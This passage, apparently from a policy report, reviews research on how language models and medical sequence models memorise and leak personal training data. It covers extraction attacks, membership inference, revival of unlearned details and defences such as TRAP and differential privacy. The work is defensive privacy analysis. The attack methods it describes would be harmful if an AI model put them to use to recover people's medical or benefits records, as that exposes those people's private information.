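Later work extracted other kinds of training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) examined the final stage of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or solve problems. Two open models, OLMo 2 and Open-Reasoner-Zero, produced many examples from that stage word for word or nearly so. Cooper also describes work that extracted a novel of more than 300 pages, almost word for word, from Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B. A famous novel appears many times in a web-scale training set, so this result is evidence of how much a model can store, but it is little guide to whether a model would store a letter that appeared in its training data once.

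### Fine-tuning on agency files

When an agency fine-tunes a language model, its own documents make up all of the new data, and the model is often trained on them several times. How much the model then reveals seems to depend heavily on what it is trained to predict.

Many agencies would fine-tune a model for a narrow job, such as reading a letter and choosing a category. The names in the letter are part of the input but never part of the answer that the model learns to give. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether models memorise such names anyway. They fine-tuned models on three collections:

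- 26,306 German hospital discharge reports, from which the model wrote follow-up plans
- 2,553 German pathology reports, from which it extracted set fields
- about 30,000 artificial financial documents, which it sorted into types

They then gave each model the 50 tokens that came before a person's name and compared its continuation with the real name. They used the most probable continuation in some tests and 32 random ones in others.

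Their results show less leakage than the paper's title suggests. On the discharge reports, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters got one name right with its most probable continuation, the same number as before fine-tuning. Szep and colleagues also counted every output that matched a name anywhere in the collection. By that measure, the model produced 719 different names before fine-tuning and an average of about 1,080 afterwards, with wide variation between training runs. The 719 must be mostly common names, because the model had not yet seen the reports.

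Fine-tuning raised the probability the model gave to the true names. But the evidence suggests the model mainly learned which names occur in the hospital's files, and only weakly learned which name belongs in which report. That could still harm someone with an unusual name if the files were asylum claims.

A model that learns to predict every word of a file leaks far more. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, for three passes over 378,035 clinical notes with the names left in. The notes came from 26,948 patients at 192 US family practices. The researchers chose patients who each had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses, gave the model different amounts of information about each patient, and had it write a clinical note. They then checked whether the note revealed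 one of those diagnoses. They repeated the test on similar patients whose notes they had left out of training.

| What the attacker knows | Average AUC for diagnoses, patients in training | Gain over similar patients left out |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job and number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus the patient's name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus some of the patient's medicines | 0.59 | 0.02 |
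| Name, birth date, date of last visit, clinician and practice | 0.74 | 0.22 |

The right-hand column measures leakage above the population baseline. There is almost none until the attacker has the details in the last row, all of which a billing clerk or a member of the household might see. With those details, the AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, and almost 96% of the generated notes copied at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's records. These notes drew on 2.8 different visits on average, so details of one appointment were enough to bring up text from others.

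The amount of copied text overstates the harm. Copied text made up 4.8% of each generated note when the attacker had only the facts in the table's top row, and 85.6% when the attacker also had the opening of the patient's latest note. But with the appointment details alone, 36% of the copied tokens were standard template text, such as lists of symptoms a patient did not have. Also, 45% of the copied passages appeared in other patients' notes.

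The diagnosis results also need some caution. The AUCs cover only the generated notes that mentioned the condition, about a third of them for abortion and HIV, so an attacker would often get no answer. Given the appointment details, at least 98% of the model's disclosures of these two diagnoses were correct. But about half of the patients in each test had the diagnosis, whereas only 0.9% of all the training patients had an HIV diagnosis. A false-alarm rate too low to show up in a test of 200 people could still make many disclosures wrong across a whole caseload.

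Several differences could explain why this model leaked so much more than those of Szep and colleagues. It was larger than most of theirs, it was trained to predict the whole note, including the name at the top, and clinicians often copy old text into new notes. Agency case files have similar headings and copied histories. An agency that only needs to sort letters would therefore probably do better to train a model to predict only each letter's category, rather than its text, although neither study compared the two approaches on the same data.

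### After the model changes hands

An agency might test its model for memorised data, find little, and pass it to a partner that fine-tunes it further. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that later training can bring memorised details back, using pairs of names and email addresses from the files of Enron, a failed US energy company. Six models learned the pairs, then recalled fewer of the addresses after training on encyclopedia text. After a short round of further fine-tuning that supplied none of the real answers, all six recalled more addresses, with gains of 6 to 21 per 100.

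The largest increase was in GPT-2 Medium, from 42 to 63 of the 100 addresses. A copy of the model that had never trained on those addresses got 13 right both before and after the same change, presumably because some work addresses are easy to guess from a name. The 21 extra addresses therefore came from the earlier training. Recovery was much weaker for randomly matched pairs, so a random case reference may be harder to recover than an address built from someone's name. The attacker must also be able to fine-tune the model and see its token probabilities, which a partner agency holding the files could do.

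A model can also reveal a memorised detail when the prompt is in a different language from the training text. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, took English web pages containing 9,005 Twitter handles, 4,695 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers. They gave seven open models the 200 tokens that preceded each detail, first in English and then translated into French, Italian, Spanish and German. The table shows how many details three of the models completed correctly from the English and Spanish prompts.

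| Model | Handles, English / Spanish | Emails, English / Spanish | Phone numbers, English / Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, multilingual | 548 / 488 | 329 / 187 | 388 / 111 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, multilingual | 591 / 440 | 328 / 227 | 285 / 61 |
| GPT-J 6B, mainly English | 1,020 / 444 | 726 / 108 | 495 / 21 |

Some of these successes may be guesses. A person's handle often resembles their name, which the translated passage still contains, and the researchers did not test a model that hadn't been trained on the pages. A phone number is much harder to guess, so the 111 numbers that Llama completed from Spanish are stronger evidence than the 488 handles. The attacker also needs something close to the original wording. When the researchers reworded the passages in English, the models completed only a quarter to a third as many handles and email addresses. When the rewording was in another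 language, they completed about a tenth as many.

These details came from the models' original training on web text, and nobody has yet repeated the test on a model fine-tuned on case files. An agency whose staff or clients write in several languages should still test for leaks in those languages too.

### Which remedies hold up

The most promising remedies for memorisation split the training data in half and compare models trained on each half. Methods for correcting a model after it has memorised something are less reliable.

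Szep and colleagues tested two such corrections. In preference training, the model learns to prefer a text with masked personal details to the original. In unlearning, further training lowers the probability of chosen names. The researchers applied unlearning to one set of names and measured the leakage of others.

In the harder test, the attacker also had the first letter of each name. The 1-billion-parameter model completed 46 names correctly on average after ordinary fine-tuning, 31 after preference training and 29 after unlearning. Differential privacy worked best for this model, reducing the total by about 40%. Under every method, the model still produced about 13 or 14 different names, nearly as many as with no protection. Preference training worked much better on an 8-billion-parameter model, where it cut correct completions from 48 to 3 with a modest loss of quality on the task.

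It is less clear how long such corrections last. Li and colleagues applied unlearning to the Enron addresses at two strengths and then repeated their fine-tuning. The share of addresses recovered rose from 71.0% to 71.3% at the weaker setting and stayed at 32.0% at the stronger one. The fine-tuning did not undo the unlearning, but at least 32% of the addresses were still recoverable before it began. Li and colleagues also cite work in which later fine-tuning did restore unlearned information, and Nazare and colleagues cite a finding that a fact deleted in English typically survives in Spanish or Chinese. If a court orders an agency to remove someone's record from a model, unlearning is therefore much weaker evidence of compliance than retraining.

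Changing the training penalty can prevent some memorisation, but it can also increase it. When Szep and colleagues alternated ordinary training with an extra penalty on names, correct completions on the discharge reports rose from 1 to 2,006, although they involved only 17 different names.

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, had more success with a penalty that does not need a list of sensitive words. They split the training data into halves and train a reference model on one of them. They then train the model they intend to release on the other half, and charge it for each token

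−log p + w × max(0, log p − log p_ref − ε)

Here p is the probability the new model assigns to the true token, p_ref is the probability the reference model assigns to it, w sets the strength of the extra penalty, and ε is a tolerance. Both models can learn that "two" often comes before "children", so the penalty is usually zero for such patterns. A phone number that appears in only one half becomes more probable in the new model but not in the reference model, and the penalty lowers that probability again.

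The researchers tested this on student essays containing real personal details and on published medical cases to which they had added invented patient numbers. It reduced memorisation almost to the level of an untrained model, with little loss of accuracy. Most general methods for preventing overfitting barely reduced memorisation. Stopping training when the model performed best on new text helped, but it protected rare personal details least, because the rest of the text determines when performance peaks.

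The method has no mathematical guarantee, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who adapts to it. The released model also learns from only half the data. But because the method produces a single model that can leak less, the protection should extend to someone who has the model's files, as long as the agency keeps the reference model private.

*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) offers a guarantee against extraction by keeping both models and combining their outputs. Suppose model A has memorised that the next digit of someone's ID number is 7, and gives 7 a probability of 0.91 and each other digit 0.01. Model B was not trained on the number and gives every digit 0.10. An older method takes the lower of the two probabilities for each digit, then rescales the results to add up to 1.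 The lower value is 0.10 for the 7 and 0.01 for each other digit, so the 7 still ends up with a probability of about 0.53.

The new method first divides each probability by the geometric mean of that model's probabilities across all the options. In model A the 7 becomes 58 and every other digit 0.64, while in model B every digit becomes 1. Taking the lower value for each digit gives 1 for the 7 and 0.64 for the rest, which rescale to about 15% and 9%, so the attacker learns very little. To reduce the leak further, the method keeps only the ten or so tokens on which fine-tuning matters most and resets the others to their values in the original public model. There is then a mathematical limit on how far the combined output can favour any token beyond what either adjusted model would.

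Segal and colleagues tested the method on invented names paired with ten-digit ID numbers, training for 50 passes over the data to encourage memorisation. An attacker who supplied a name recovered the full number 73% of the time from an ordinary fine-tuned model and less than 0.1% of the time from the combined model. Accuracy on new text did not fall. The method protected ordinary prose well but not completely. An attacker given the preceding words of a mathematical abstract from the training data predicted the next token correctly 84% of the time without protection and 46% of the time with it. The figure for a model that had never seen the abstract was 38%.

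The guarantee holds only if each sensitive record is in just one half of the data. An agency would have to put all of a claimant's letters, forms and case notes in the same half, along with any relative's file that repeats the same details. This is harder when several agencies have pooled records under slightly different names. The method also protects only against people whom the agency restricts to the combined output. A contractor who holds the two models' files can query each model separately, and the one trained on the claimant's half may still output the number.

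## Models that generate coded personal histories

Some generative models continue a person's record instead of a passage of text. Each training record lists codes for events such as diagnoses, blood tests and prescriptions, in the order they happened. These records usually have no names or phone numbers to extract, so an attacker would describe part of someone's history and see whether the model fills in the rest.

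### How a history becomes a sequence

A hospital patient's record might look like this:

age 48 → arrives at emergency department → fall → 3 hours pass → discharged → 14 months pass → blood test, low sodium

Every item in a personal history is a token, including the gaps in time between events. The model learns to predict the next token, as a language model does, and can then generate possible futures one event at a time.

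A user can estimate the chance of a later diagnosis by generating several hundred futures from the same history and counting how many include that diagnosis. If 93 out of 300 include alcohol abuse, the estimate is 31%.

The review *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) lists four medical models that work this way: Foresight, ETHOS, CoMET and Delphi-2M. The method also applies outside medicine. The Danish model life2vec uses national registers that cover work as well as health, and a benefits agency could code a claimant's history as a claim, a change of address, a missed appointment and an appeal.

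Government registers suit these models because the events already have codes and a personal number often links them, whereas clinical free text needs much more preparation. Agencies also have a reason to use as many records as possible. Real World Data Science (2025) describes Microsoft research in which such models improved predictably with more data, computing power and model size.

Leaked training data is harder to recognise in coded records than in prose. If a language model reproduces 50 tokens of a caseworker's letter, it has almost certainly memorised them. But thousands of patients may share a long run of routine blood tests with normal results, so a model could match one patient's record without having memorised it. A correct diagnosis is also ambiguous evidence of memorisation, because the model is designed to predict diagnoses.

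### Foresight

*Foresight* (2022) describes the original Foresight model, which predicted patients' medical events from hospital records, including written notes. Researchers at University College London and King's College London later built a national version, described in NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. They trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England, covering November 2018 to December 2023. The records contained more than 10 billion events (roughly 175 per person) of over 40,000 types. The researchers worked in NHS England's secure data environment, a controlled computing facility that neither the records nor the trained model may leave. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reported that the project used Meta's Llama 2 and that Meta had no access to patient data.

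De-identification removed only some of the information that can identify a patient. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint by a patient-privacy campaign group, explains that a pseudonym replaces each patient's name, address, date of birth and NHS number, while the other fields are unchanged. The dates on which a mother of three gave birth therefore remain in the data, and almost certainly no other woman shares all three. Anyone who found her by those dates could read every other event recorded under the same pseudonym. The claim is plausible because about 1,600 babies are born in England on a typical day, and two more dates would distinguish almost any mother from the others who gave birth that day.

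However, this risk comes from the training data, which an attacker could see only by getting into the secure environment. To learn the same things from the model, the attacker would have to enter the woman's births and have the model continue with her actual diagnoses. That would work only if the model had memorised the diagnoses or if they were easy to guess from the births.

The project stopped in June 2025 because of a dispute over permission. The joint GP computing committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said it had not known that researchers were training an AI model on GP data collected for COVID-19 research. The committee asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator. According to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused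 over GP data concern* (2025), NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it, but said that a group of GP representatives had reviewed the data-sharing agreement.

Both sides may be right about the review. medConfidential quotes official minutes that date the GP group's discussions to June 2020 and July 2021, and says work on Foresight began in 2023. The group could have approved a general agreement on COVID-19 research without considering a generative model. Nobody has shown that Foresight revealed a patient's record.

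Foresight still appears to be on hold. NHS England describes it as "currently paused" on a page last edited in July 2025, and medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* (2026) reports that the pause continues. According to medConfidential, which opposes the project, the ICO accepted that Foresight was a COVID-19 project and held NHS England legally responsible for the data, not Health Data Research UK, the charity that arranged the researchers' access. The ICO does not seem to have published its findings. An entry in its log of information requests, *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), shows that it withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight.

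medConfidential also reports that a new legal direction in 2026 allowed wider reuse of the pandemic GP data. That might settle the question of permission for future projects, but it has no bearing on how much a model memorises.

No memorisation test on the national model appears to have been published. In August 2026 the Foresight team released a preprint, which medConfidential quotes at length. The researchers had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training dataset, and had begun to measure how well these predicted COVID-19 outcomes. They had not asked to export any results before the pause, and medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says the preprint contains no outputs. The team may have tested for memorisation inside the secure environment without publishing the results.

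Patients could only partly control whether the model learned from their data. ZME Science reported that the researchers excluded the GP records of people who had opted out of sharing them, but that the opt-out did not cover hospital visits or vaccinations. It also quoted Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford, who called protecting patients in powerful generative models "an open, unsolved scientific problem" and wanted such models to stay under strict NHS control.

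### Tests on a public hospital dataset

Evidence about leakage from coded histories has to come from models that outsiders can examine. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) devised six tests and ran them on EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a research dataset of de-identified hospital records. This let them compare the model's output with real training records.

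The attacker has only black-box access. Each prompt was empty or contained either a patient's age or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the patient's record. Age is the only demographic information EHRMamba2 accepts.

The first test measured how closely generated histories resembled the real ones. For 3,000 training patients, the researchers generated futures of 100 codes and calculated their distance from what had happened. Swapping one antibiotic for another added little to the distance, replacing it with an unrelated drug added more, and each hour by which an event was mistimed added a penalty. Longer prompts brought the generated histories closer to the real ones. But resemblance was a poor guide to harm, because the closest matches were short records full of common laboratory tests, mostly with normal results, and the model produced rare codes less often than they occurred in the data.

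In the second test, Tonekaboni and colleagues looked for diagnoses that patients might want to hide. They chose three groups: infectious diseases such as HIV and hepatitis, substance abuse, and mental illnesses such as schizophrenia. They removed any codes directly related to the diagnosis from the prompt, generated futures and checked whether the diagnosis appeared. The table shows the AUC for each group.

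| What the attacker enters | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.548 | 0.622 | 0.604 |
| First 10 codes | 0.672 | 0.706 | 0.669 |
| First 20 codes | 0.697 | 0.719 | 0.681 |
| First 50 codes | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.724 |

A patient's age alone reveals little, but 50 codes, perhaps from a discharge letter or an insurance file, let someone rank patients by risk much better than chance.

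The researchers flagged a patient when a diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the generated futures, which happened for few patients. With 50 codes, they flagged 23 patients for infectious disease. Of these, 41% had such a diagnosis, compared with fewer than 5% of all patients tested, but the flags missed more than 98% of the patients who had one. For mental illness, they flagged 202 patients; 72% of the flags were correct, and they identified 11% of those affected. An attacker would usually get no clear answer, but could find it worth acting on the few that were clear.

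The rise from 0.548 to 0.742 could be entirely ordinary prediction, or it could include some leakage from memorisation. A model that had learned only general medicine would also predict better from 50 codes than from 10. Results for patients left out of training would provide a baseline, but the researchers did not report them for this test, although they used such patients in two of their other tests.

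### An HIV prediction and an alcohol prediction

Tonekaboni and colleagues illustrate the difference with tuberculosis. A good model should flag possible tuberculosis in a 36-year-old with a cough and weight loss, but not in a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient had tuberculosis in the training data.

Two of the flagged patients seem to fall on opposite sides of this line. The prompt for one included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of white blood cell, and the model predicted HIV in more than 30% of futures. The researchers consider this reasonable because low counts are common in people with HIV. Doctors also often order these counts to monitor HIV, so the order itself may be as strong a clue as the result.

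The other patient was a 48-year-old with a history of falls who was transferred to the emergency department and discharged soon afterwards. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the futures it generated. Tonekaboni and colleagues saw no clinical cue for this prediction and marked the case for further investigation.

The two differ less than they seem to. Repeated falls at 48 are unusual, and alcohol is one plausible cause, so a model could have learned the link from other patients. The score was also barely over the threshold. If it came from 300 generated futures, the margin of error from random variation alone would be about five percentage points either way, and a second run might not have flagged the patient.

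An outsider who received this prediction would not know whether the model had remembered the patient or made an educated guess.

### Telling memory from inference

The perturbation test tries to settle such cases by changing details that identify the patient and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. One year of age makes no medical difference, so if changing the patient's age from 48 to 49 removes the alcohol prediction, the model may have been responding to one person's record. If the prediction fades only when the age is changed to 80, the model has probably learned how alcohol abuse varies with age.

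Tonekaboni and colleagues first tried the test on an artificial model that generated sequences of digits. They had built in a rule that any sequence starting with 0 and 1 would lead to a 9, which was otherwise rare. Every sequence generated from the original opening contained a 9. When they changed the first digit, the share dropped to about 2.5%, so the test detected the planted memory.

The researchers varied only age when they tested the hospital model. For two correct predictions, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the model gave similar answers for people of similar ages. The alcohol abuse prediction became less likely for older people. The researchers took the similarity between neighbouring ages as a sign that the model relied on general trends.

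That is reasonable evidence against a memory tied to the patient's exact age, but a model could also identify a patient from an unusual combination of codes alone. The prediction would then survive every change of age and look like general knowledge. The artificial model could not reveal this weakness, because its planted memory depended on the digit that the researchers changed. The paper is also inconsistent about how to read the result. In the main text, a prediction that disappears is a sign of memorisation, but in an appendix the sign is a prediction that persists.

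The subgroup test checks whether rare patients are more exposed. The researchers entered a patient's age with a diagnosis or procedure that occurred only once in the training data, then looked for sensitive diagnoses in the output. Two prompts caused concern, one with dependence on sedatives and the other with a mild manic episode. But these codes are close to the sensitive diagnoses, so the model could have linked them without having memorized any patient's record. Among patients aged 85 or over, about 5% of the dataset, the model flagged nobody and its AUCs stayed between 0.465 and 0.566. This is somewhat reassuring for that group, but it does not cover people with rare diseases or unusual treatment.

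### Two reassuring results

The remaining tests showed little leakage, but neither was a strong attack. In the probing test, the attacker trains a separate classifier to detect a sensitive diagnosis from an embedding, the model's internal summary of a patient's first codes. The classifier's AUCs ranged from 0.500 to 0.566, and Tonekaboni and colleagues concluded that such information was difficult to extract.

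That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the table above. The futures the model generated from the same 50 codes predicted infectious disease with an AUC of 0.742, so the model must have used relevant information from the prompt. The classifier may have been too weak to detect that information. Many of its scores were exactly 0.500, which can happen when a classifier gives everyone the same answer.

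The membership inference test compared 10,000 samples from the training and test patients, using up to 1,024 tokens of each history. The score was based on the codes to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities, since a model should assign higher probabilities to rare events in a record it was trained on. Training patients scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The attack did not use reference models, which had made a large difference in tests on language models, and it compared averages, which can hide a few highly exposed patients.

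The six tests are more useful for finding suspicious predictions than for explaining them. They don't clearly prove that EHRMamba2 leaked an individual's record, nor do they rule it out. A direct check would be to train a second model without the flagged patient's record and enter the same prompt. If both models predicted alcohol abuse in about 31% of futures, the patient's record would have added nothing to the prediction.

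Retraining a national model for every flagged patient would be impractical, but the Foresight researchers could compare the model's sensitive predictions for patients in their existing test set with its predictions for similar patients in the training data. They could do this without taking any records out of the secure environment. The comparison will matter more if the project resumes as planned. According to NHS England, the team calls its current data "broad but shallow" and hopes to add clinicians' notes, blood tests and scans. The model would then have more to learn from, but an attacker could also recover more information.

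## What makes a record recoverable, and what joining agency data changes

How much an attacker can recover about someone depends on how often that person's details appear in the training data, how unusual those details are, how the agency trained the model, and what the attacker already knows. Joining several agencies' files changes most of these conditions, which can raise or lower the risk.

### Repetition

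Each time a phone number comes up in training, the software adjusts the parameters to make that number slightly more probable. The effect of one adjustment is usually lost among millions of others, but repeated adjustments add up. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a sequence about 1,000 times as often when it appeared ten times in their training data as when it appeared once.

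*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, November 2026) measured the effect in fine-tuning. The researchers added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to 75,000 training examples as canaries, which are values planted to measure memorisation. Each canary appeared between 1 and 50 times, and training made three passes through the data. The attacker then gave each model the text that came before a canary and checked whether the model produced the canary. The table shows the share of canaries recovered. For the last column, the researchers used the training settings that gave each model its best task performance, instead of the same settings for all four models.

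| Model | Once | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times | 50 times | 10 times, settings chosen per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 16% | 64% | 95% | 100% | 69% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1% | 47% | 88% | 94% | 100% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 8% | 62% | 94% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 46% | 96% |

With the shared settings, the models produced hardly any of the values that appeared only once, so lucky guesses explain almost none of the repeated values they produced. Noor and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on the same 50 values at each number of copies. It produced none of them after one copy, 36% after five and 90% after ten, so the repeated values were not simply easier to learn.

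With the shared settings, ten copies were enough to expose most values in two of the models, while Gemma 3 needed 50. The number of copies at which the first value leaked also varied between three training runs of the same model, from 2 to 5 for Llama and from 10 to 20 for Gemma 3. But the last column shows that the settings can matter more than the choice of model. Gemma 3 looked safe at ten copies until the researchers chose settings to suit it. It then also produced about 30% of the values that appeared once, with wide variation between runs. An agency therefore can't rely on someone else's test to determine how many copies are safe.

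The experiment favoured the attacker in one respect, because every copy was identical and the attacker used the exact wording from training. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested copies that differ slightly. They planted sequences of 100 tokens in books, fine-tuned a model on them and ran a membership inference attack. The attack's AUC was 0.59 for a sequence that appeared once and 0.90 for one that appeared ten times. When they changed four tokens in each of the extra copies, the ten-copy AUC fell only to 0.87, and with 32 tokens changed it was still 0.68. Ten versions of one form letter with different dates probably act much like ten copies. These results do not show what happens when the same phone number appears in ten otherwise unrelated documents.

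Noor and colleagues also tried gradient clipping, which caps how far one training example can move the parameters. At ten copies, clipping cut the share of values they recovered from Llama from 64% to 2%. At 50 copies, they still recovered every value from Llama, and they recovered more from Gemma 3 than they had without clipping. The cap applies to each copy separately, so the effects of many copies can still add up. When they also added random noise to provide differential privacy, they recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts, but Llama's accuracy on a test of logical inference fell to 47%, from 81% with clipping alone.

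### Rare records

In models that predict an outcome, the exposed records are often those that few others resemble, like the widowed fisherman's claim. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, the theoretical work that the NIST taxonomy cites, explains why developers may be unable to prevent this without losing accuracy. Feldman defines the memorisation of a record's outcome as

P(model gives the right outcome | trained with the record) − P(model gives the right outcome | trained without it)

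If models trained on the fisherman's claim predict his overpayment 95% of the time and models trained without it do so 5% of the time, the difference is 0.9. Feldman suggests treating anything above a fixed level, such as 0.5, as memorised. The argument that accurate models need such memorisation runs as follows:

1. Many populations consist of a few common types and a long tail of rare ones. A table of n records will contain many types with only one example.
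2. Some of those types make up about one in n of the population. More of them will turn up among future cases, so remembering the outcome of the single example improves later predictions.
3. Other types are so rare that the model will probably never meet another, and remembering the example gains nothing.
4. With only one example, no training method can tell these two situations apart. To do well on the first, it has to memorise both.

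Feldman gives an example with 50,000 records, roughly as many as in the benefits table, drawn from 50,000 types. The second most common type is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. About 17% of the records are each the only one of their type. A model that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate. With ten possible outcomes, the best achievable rate is about 15%.

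Experiments on images support the theory. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) found that memorising some training images significantly improved a network's accuracy on new images that looked similar.

The argument for memorizing rare records applies only where the model cannot work out the rare outcome from other records, and where that outcome may help with later cases. It gives no reason to store a claimant's case reference, which no future claimant will share. An agency could also decide that a few points of accuracy are not worth the exposure, but the loss of accuracy would fall mainly on unusual people. A model that has not learned from the only fisherman in its training data, for example, is more likely to be wrong about the next one.

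### Overfitting and model size

Longer training can increase leakage without making a model more useful. In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained small classifiers on existing image models' numerical summaries of chest X-rays. The table gives results for one image model on the CheXpert data. The attack is LiRA, and both result columns are AUCs.

| Classifier | Passes over the data | Diagnosis | Membership inference |
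|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no hidden units | 30 | 0.779 | 0.694 |
| 8 hidden units | 30 | 0.665 | 0.552 |
| 512 hidden units | 5 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| 512 hidden units | 30 | 0.770 | 0.907 |

After five passes through the training data, the largest classifier leaked no more than the linear one. Another 25 passes made it leak far more without improving its diagnoses. A very small classifier leaked less but was much worse at diagnosis. The pattern was similar on a second X-ray dataset, although with another image model, stopping early lowered diagnostic AUC by about 0.02.

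The type of model matters too. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, trained three types of model on emergency-visit records and checked whether including a patient's records in training changed the predictions for those records. They detected a change for 94% of records with a random forest, 4% with a neural network and 0.8% with logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. These figures count every detectable change, including very small ones, so they do not mean an attacker could identify 94% of patients. They suggest that an agency should compare a random forest with a simpler formula before it shares either.

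*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that a language model can store at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a billion parameters could therefore hold about 450 megabytes of detail about particular training examples. Once the training data exceed this limit, the model begins to rely more on patterns that many examples share, and membership inference becomes harder for the average record. If the same limit applied to a network trained on the benefits table, and each claim contained perhaps 100 bits of information, about 1.4 million parameters could store all 50,000 rows. This extrapolates from a different kind of model, but it shows how easily a modern network's capacity can exceed the information in an agency's dataset.

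Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this dilution in *Hubble* by planting biographies, book passages and test questions up to 256 times in training text of either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Models memorised the same text less well in the larger collection, so risk depended on how often the text appeared relative to the size of the collection. Models could also forget text that appeared only early in training, although Li and colleagues' experiment with the Enron addresses suggests that some forgotten details can return.

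*Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (2024) found that, in fine-tuned image classifiers, the success of membership inference falls as a power of the number of training examples per class. Adding a million taxpayers' records to other classes would therefore probably do little to protect someone in a class of ten from membership inference.

### What the attacker already knows

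Specific facts help an attacker find the training data about one person. In Ronaghi and colleagues' study of family-practice notes, details of a patient's last visit helped extract far more information than age or occupation did.

An attacker may be able to use a newer record on a person to infer that an older one was in the training data, without having the older one. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle and colleagues trained models on patients' earlier records and tested them on later records left out of training. Training a random forest on a patient's earlier visits detectably changed its predictions for 2.25% of later visits. In a large collection of electrocardiograms, the effect sometimes remained more than 25 years later. These results suggest that such an attack is possible, but the researchers did not run one on the later records.

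The same effect can cause harm without an attacker. When patients returned with a new condition, models trained on their earlier records were more likely to miss it. A benefits model might similarly keep giving a returning claimant a high score because of an old overpayment, though nobody has tested that.

### Finding exposed people before release

Recent audits suggest that an agency trying to find and remove unusual records in advance would catch only some of the exposed people, even if such records leak most.

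Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, studied synthetic text, which a model generates so that an organisation can publish it in place of real documents. The attacker sees the published text and tries to tell whether a given real document was in the training data. In a collection of EU legal documents, the attack identified 50% of the most unusual documents and 12% of randomly chosen ones, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Differential privacy greatly reduced the leakage, but about 40% of the remaining leakage typically came from a tenth of the records.

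The researchers then tried to predict which records would leak from their length, how unusual they were, whether they had near-duplicates, and how many rare phrases, names and numbers they contained. None of the 210 tests was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Which records were exposed also varied between text generators. However, the groups contained only 16 to 71 records, too few to detect weak relationships. The results show that these features are poor predictors of which individual records will leak, but unusual records can still be at greater risk as a group.

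Askari and Golnari had slightly more success with X-rays. Patients with many or rare findings, or with images unlike anyone else's, tended to be more exposed. But together, the features they tested explained only 7% to 30% of the differences in exposure between patients when each patient's score was an average over their images or came from one image chosen at random. How clearly an image revealed a patient's age, sex or race explained almost none of these differences.

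An agency should still look at how privacy risk differs between groups. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, ran membership inference separately on subgroups in several tabular datasets and found differences that did not show in the overall averages. The size of these differences depended on the type of model, the size of the subgroup and any adjustments the developers had made to treat groups more equally. Such adjustments did not consistently increase the risk.

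Membership scores are also a poor guide to which details a language model will repeat. Noor and colleagues used three such scores to predict which of their planted values an attacker would recover, with AUCs from 0.54 to 0.69. An agency that removes only the records with high scores could leave a recoverable phone number in the data.

### What pooling changes

Few researchers have tested models trained on linked agency files, so most conclusions about pooling are inferences from other data. The effects depend on whether agencies stack their files, which adds people or documents to one collection, or link them, which adds facts to each person's row.

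Stacking files can dilute each record's influence by adding more records, an effect Wei and colleagues measured in language models. Linking adds columns without adding people, so it doesn't offer this protection. It also creates combinations of facts that no single file contained, and by Feldman's argument, memorising a person's record improves a model's accuracy more when that person's combination is unique.

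The closest measurements come from synthetic databases. Ward, Wang and Cheng (2026), in *Finding Connections*, studied models that generate several linked tables, such as customers and their transactions. They built a test case in which only the number of transactions revealed whether a customer was in the training data. Attacks that treated the data as a single table did no better than guessing, while an attack that used the links had an AUC of 0.999. Testing each table separately can therefore miss a leak that depends on the links. The researchers also found leakage across tables in generators trained on real databases.

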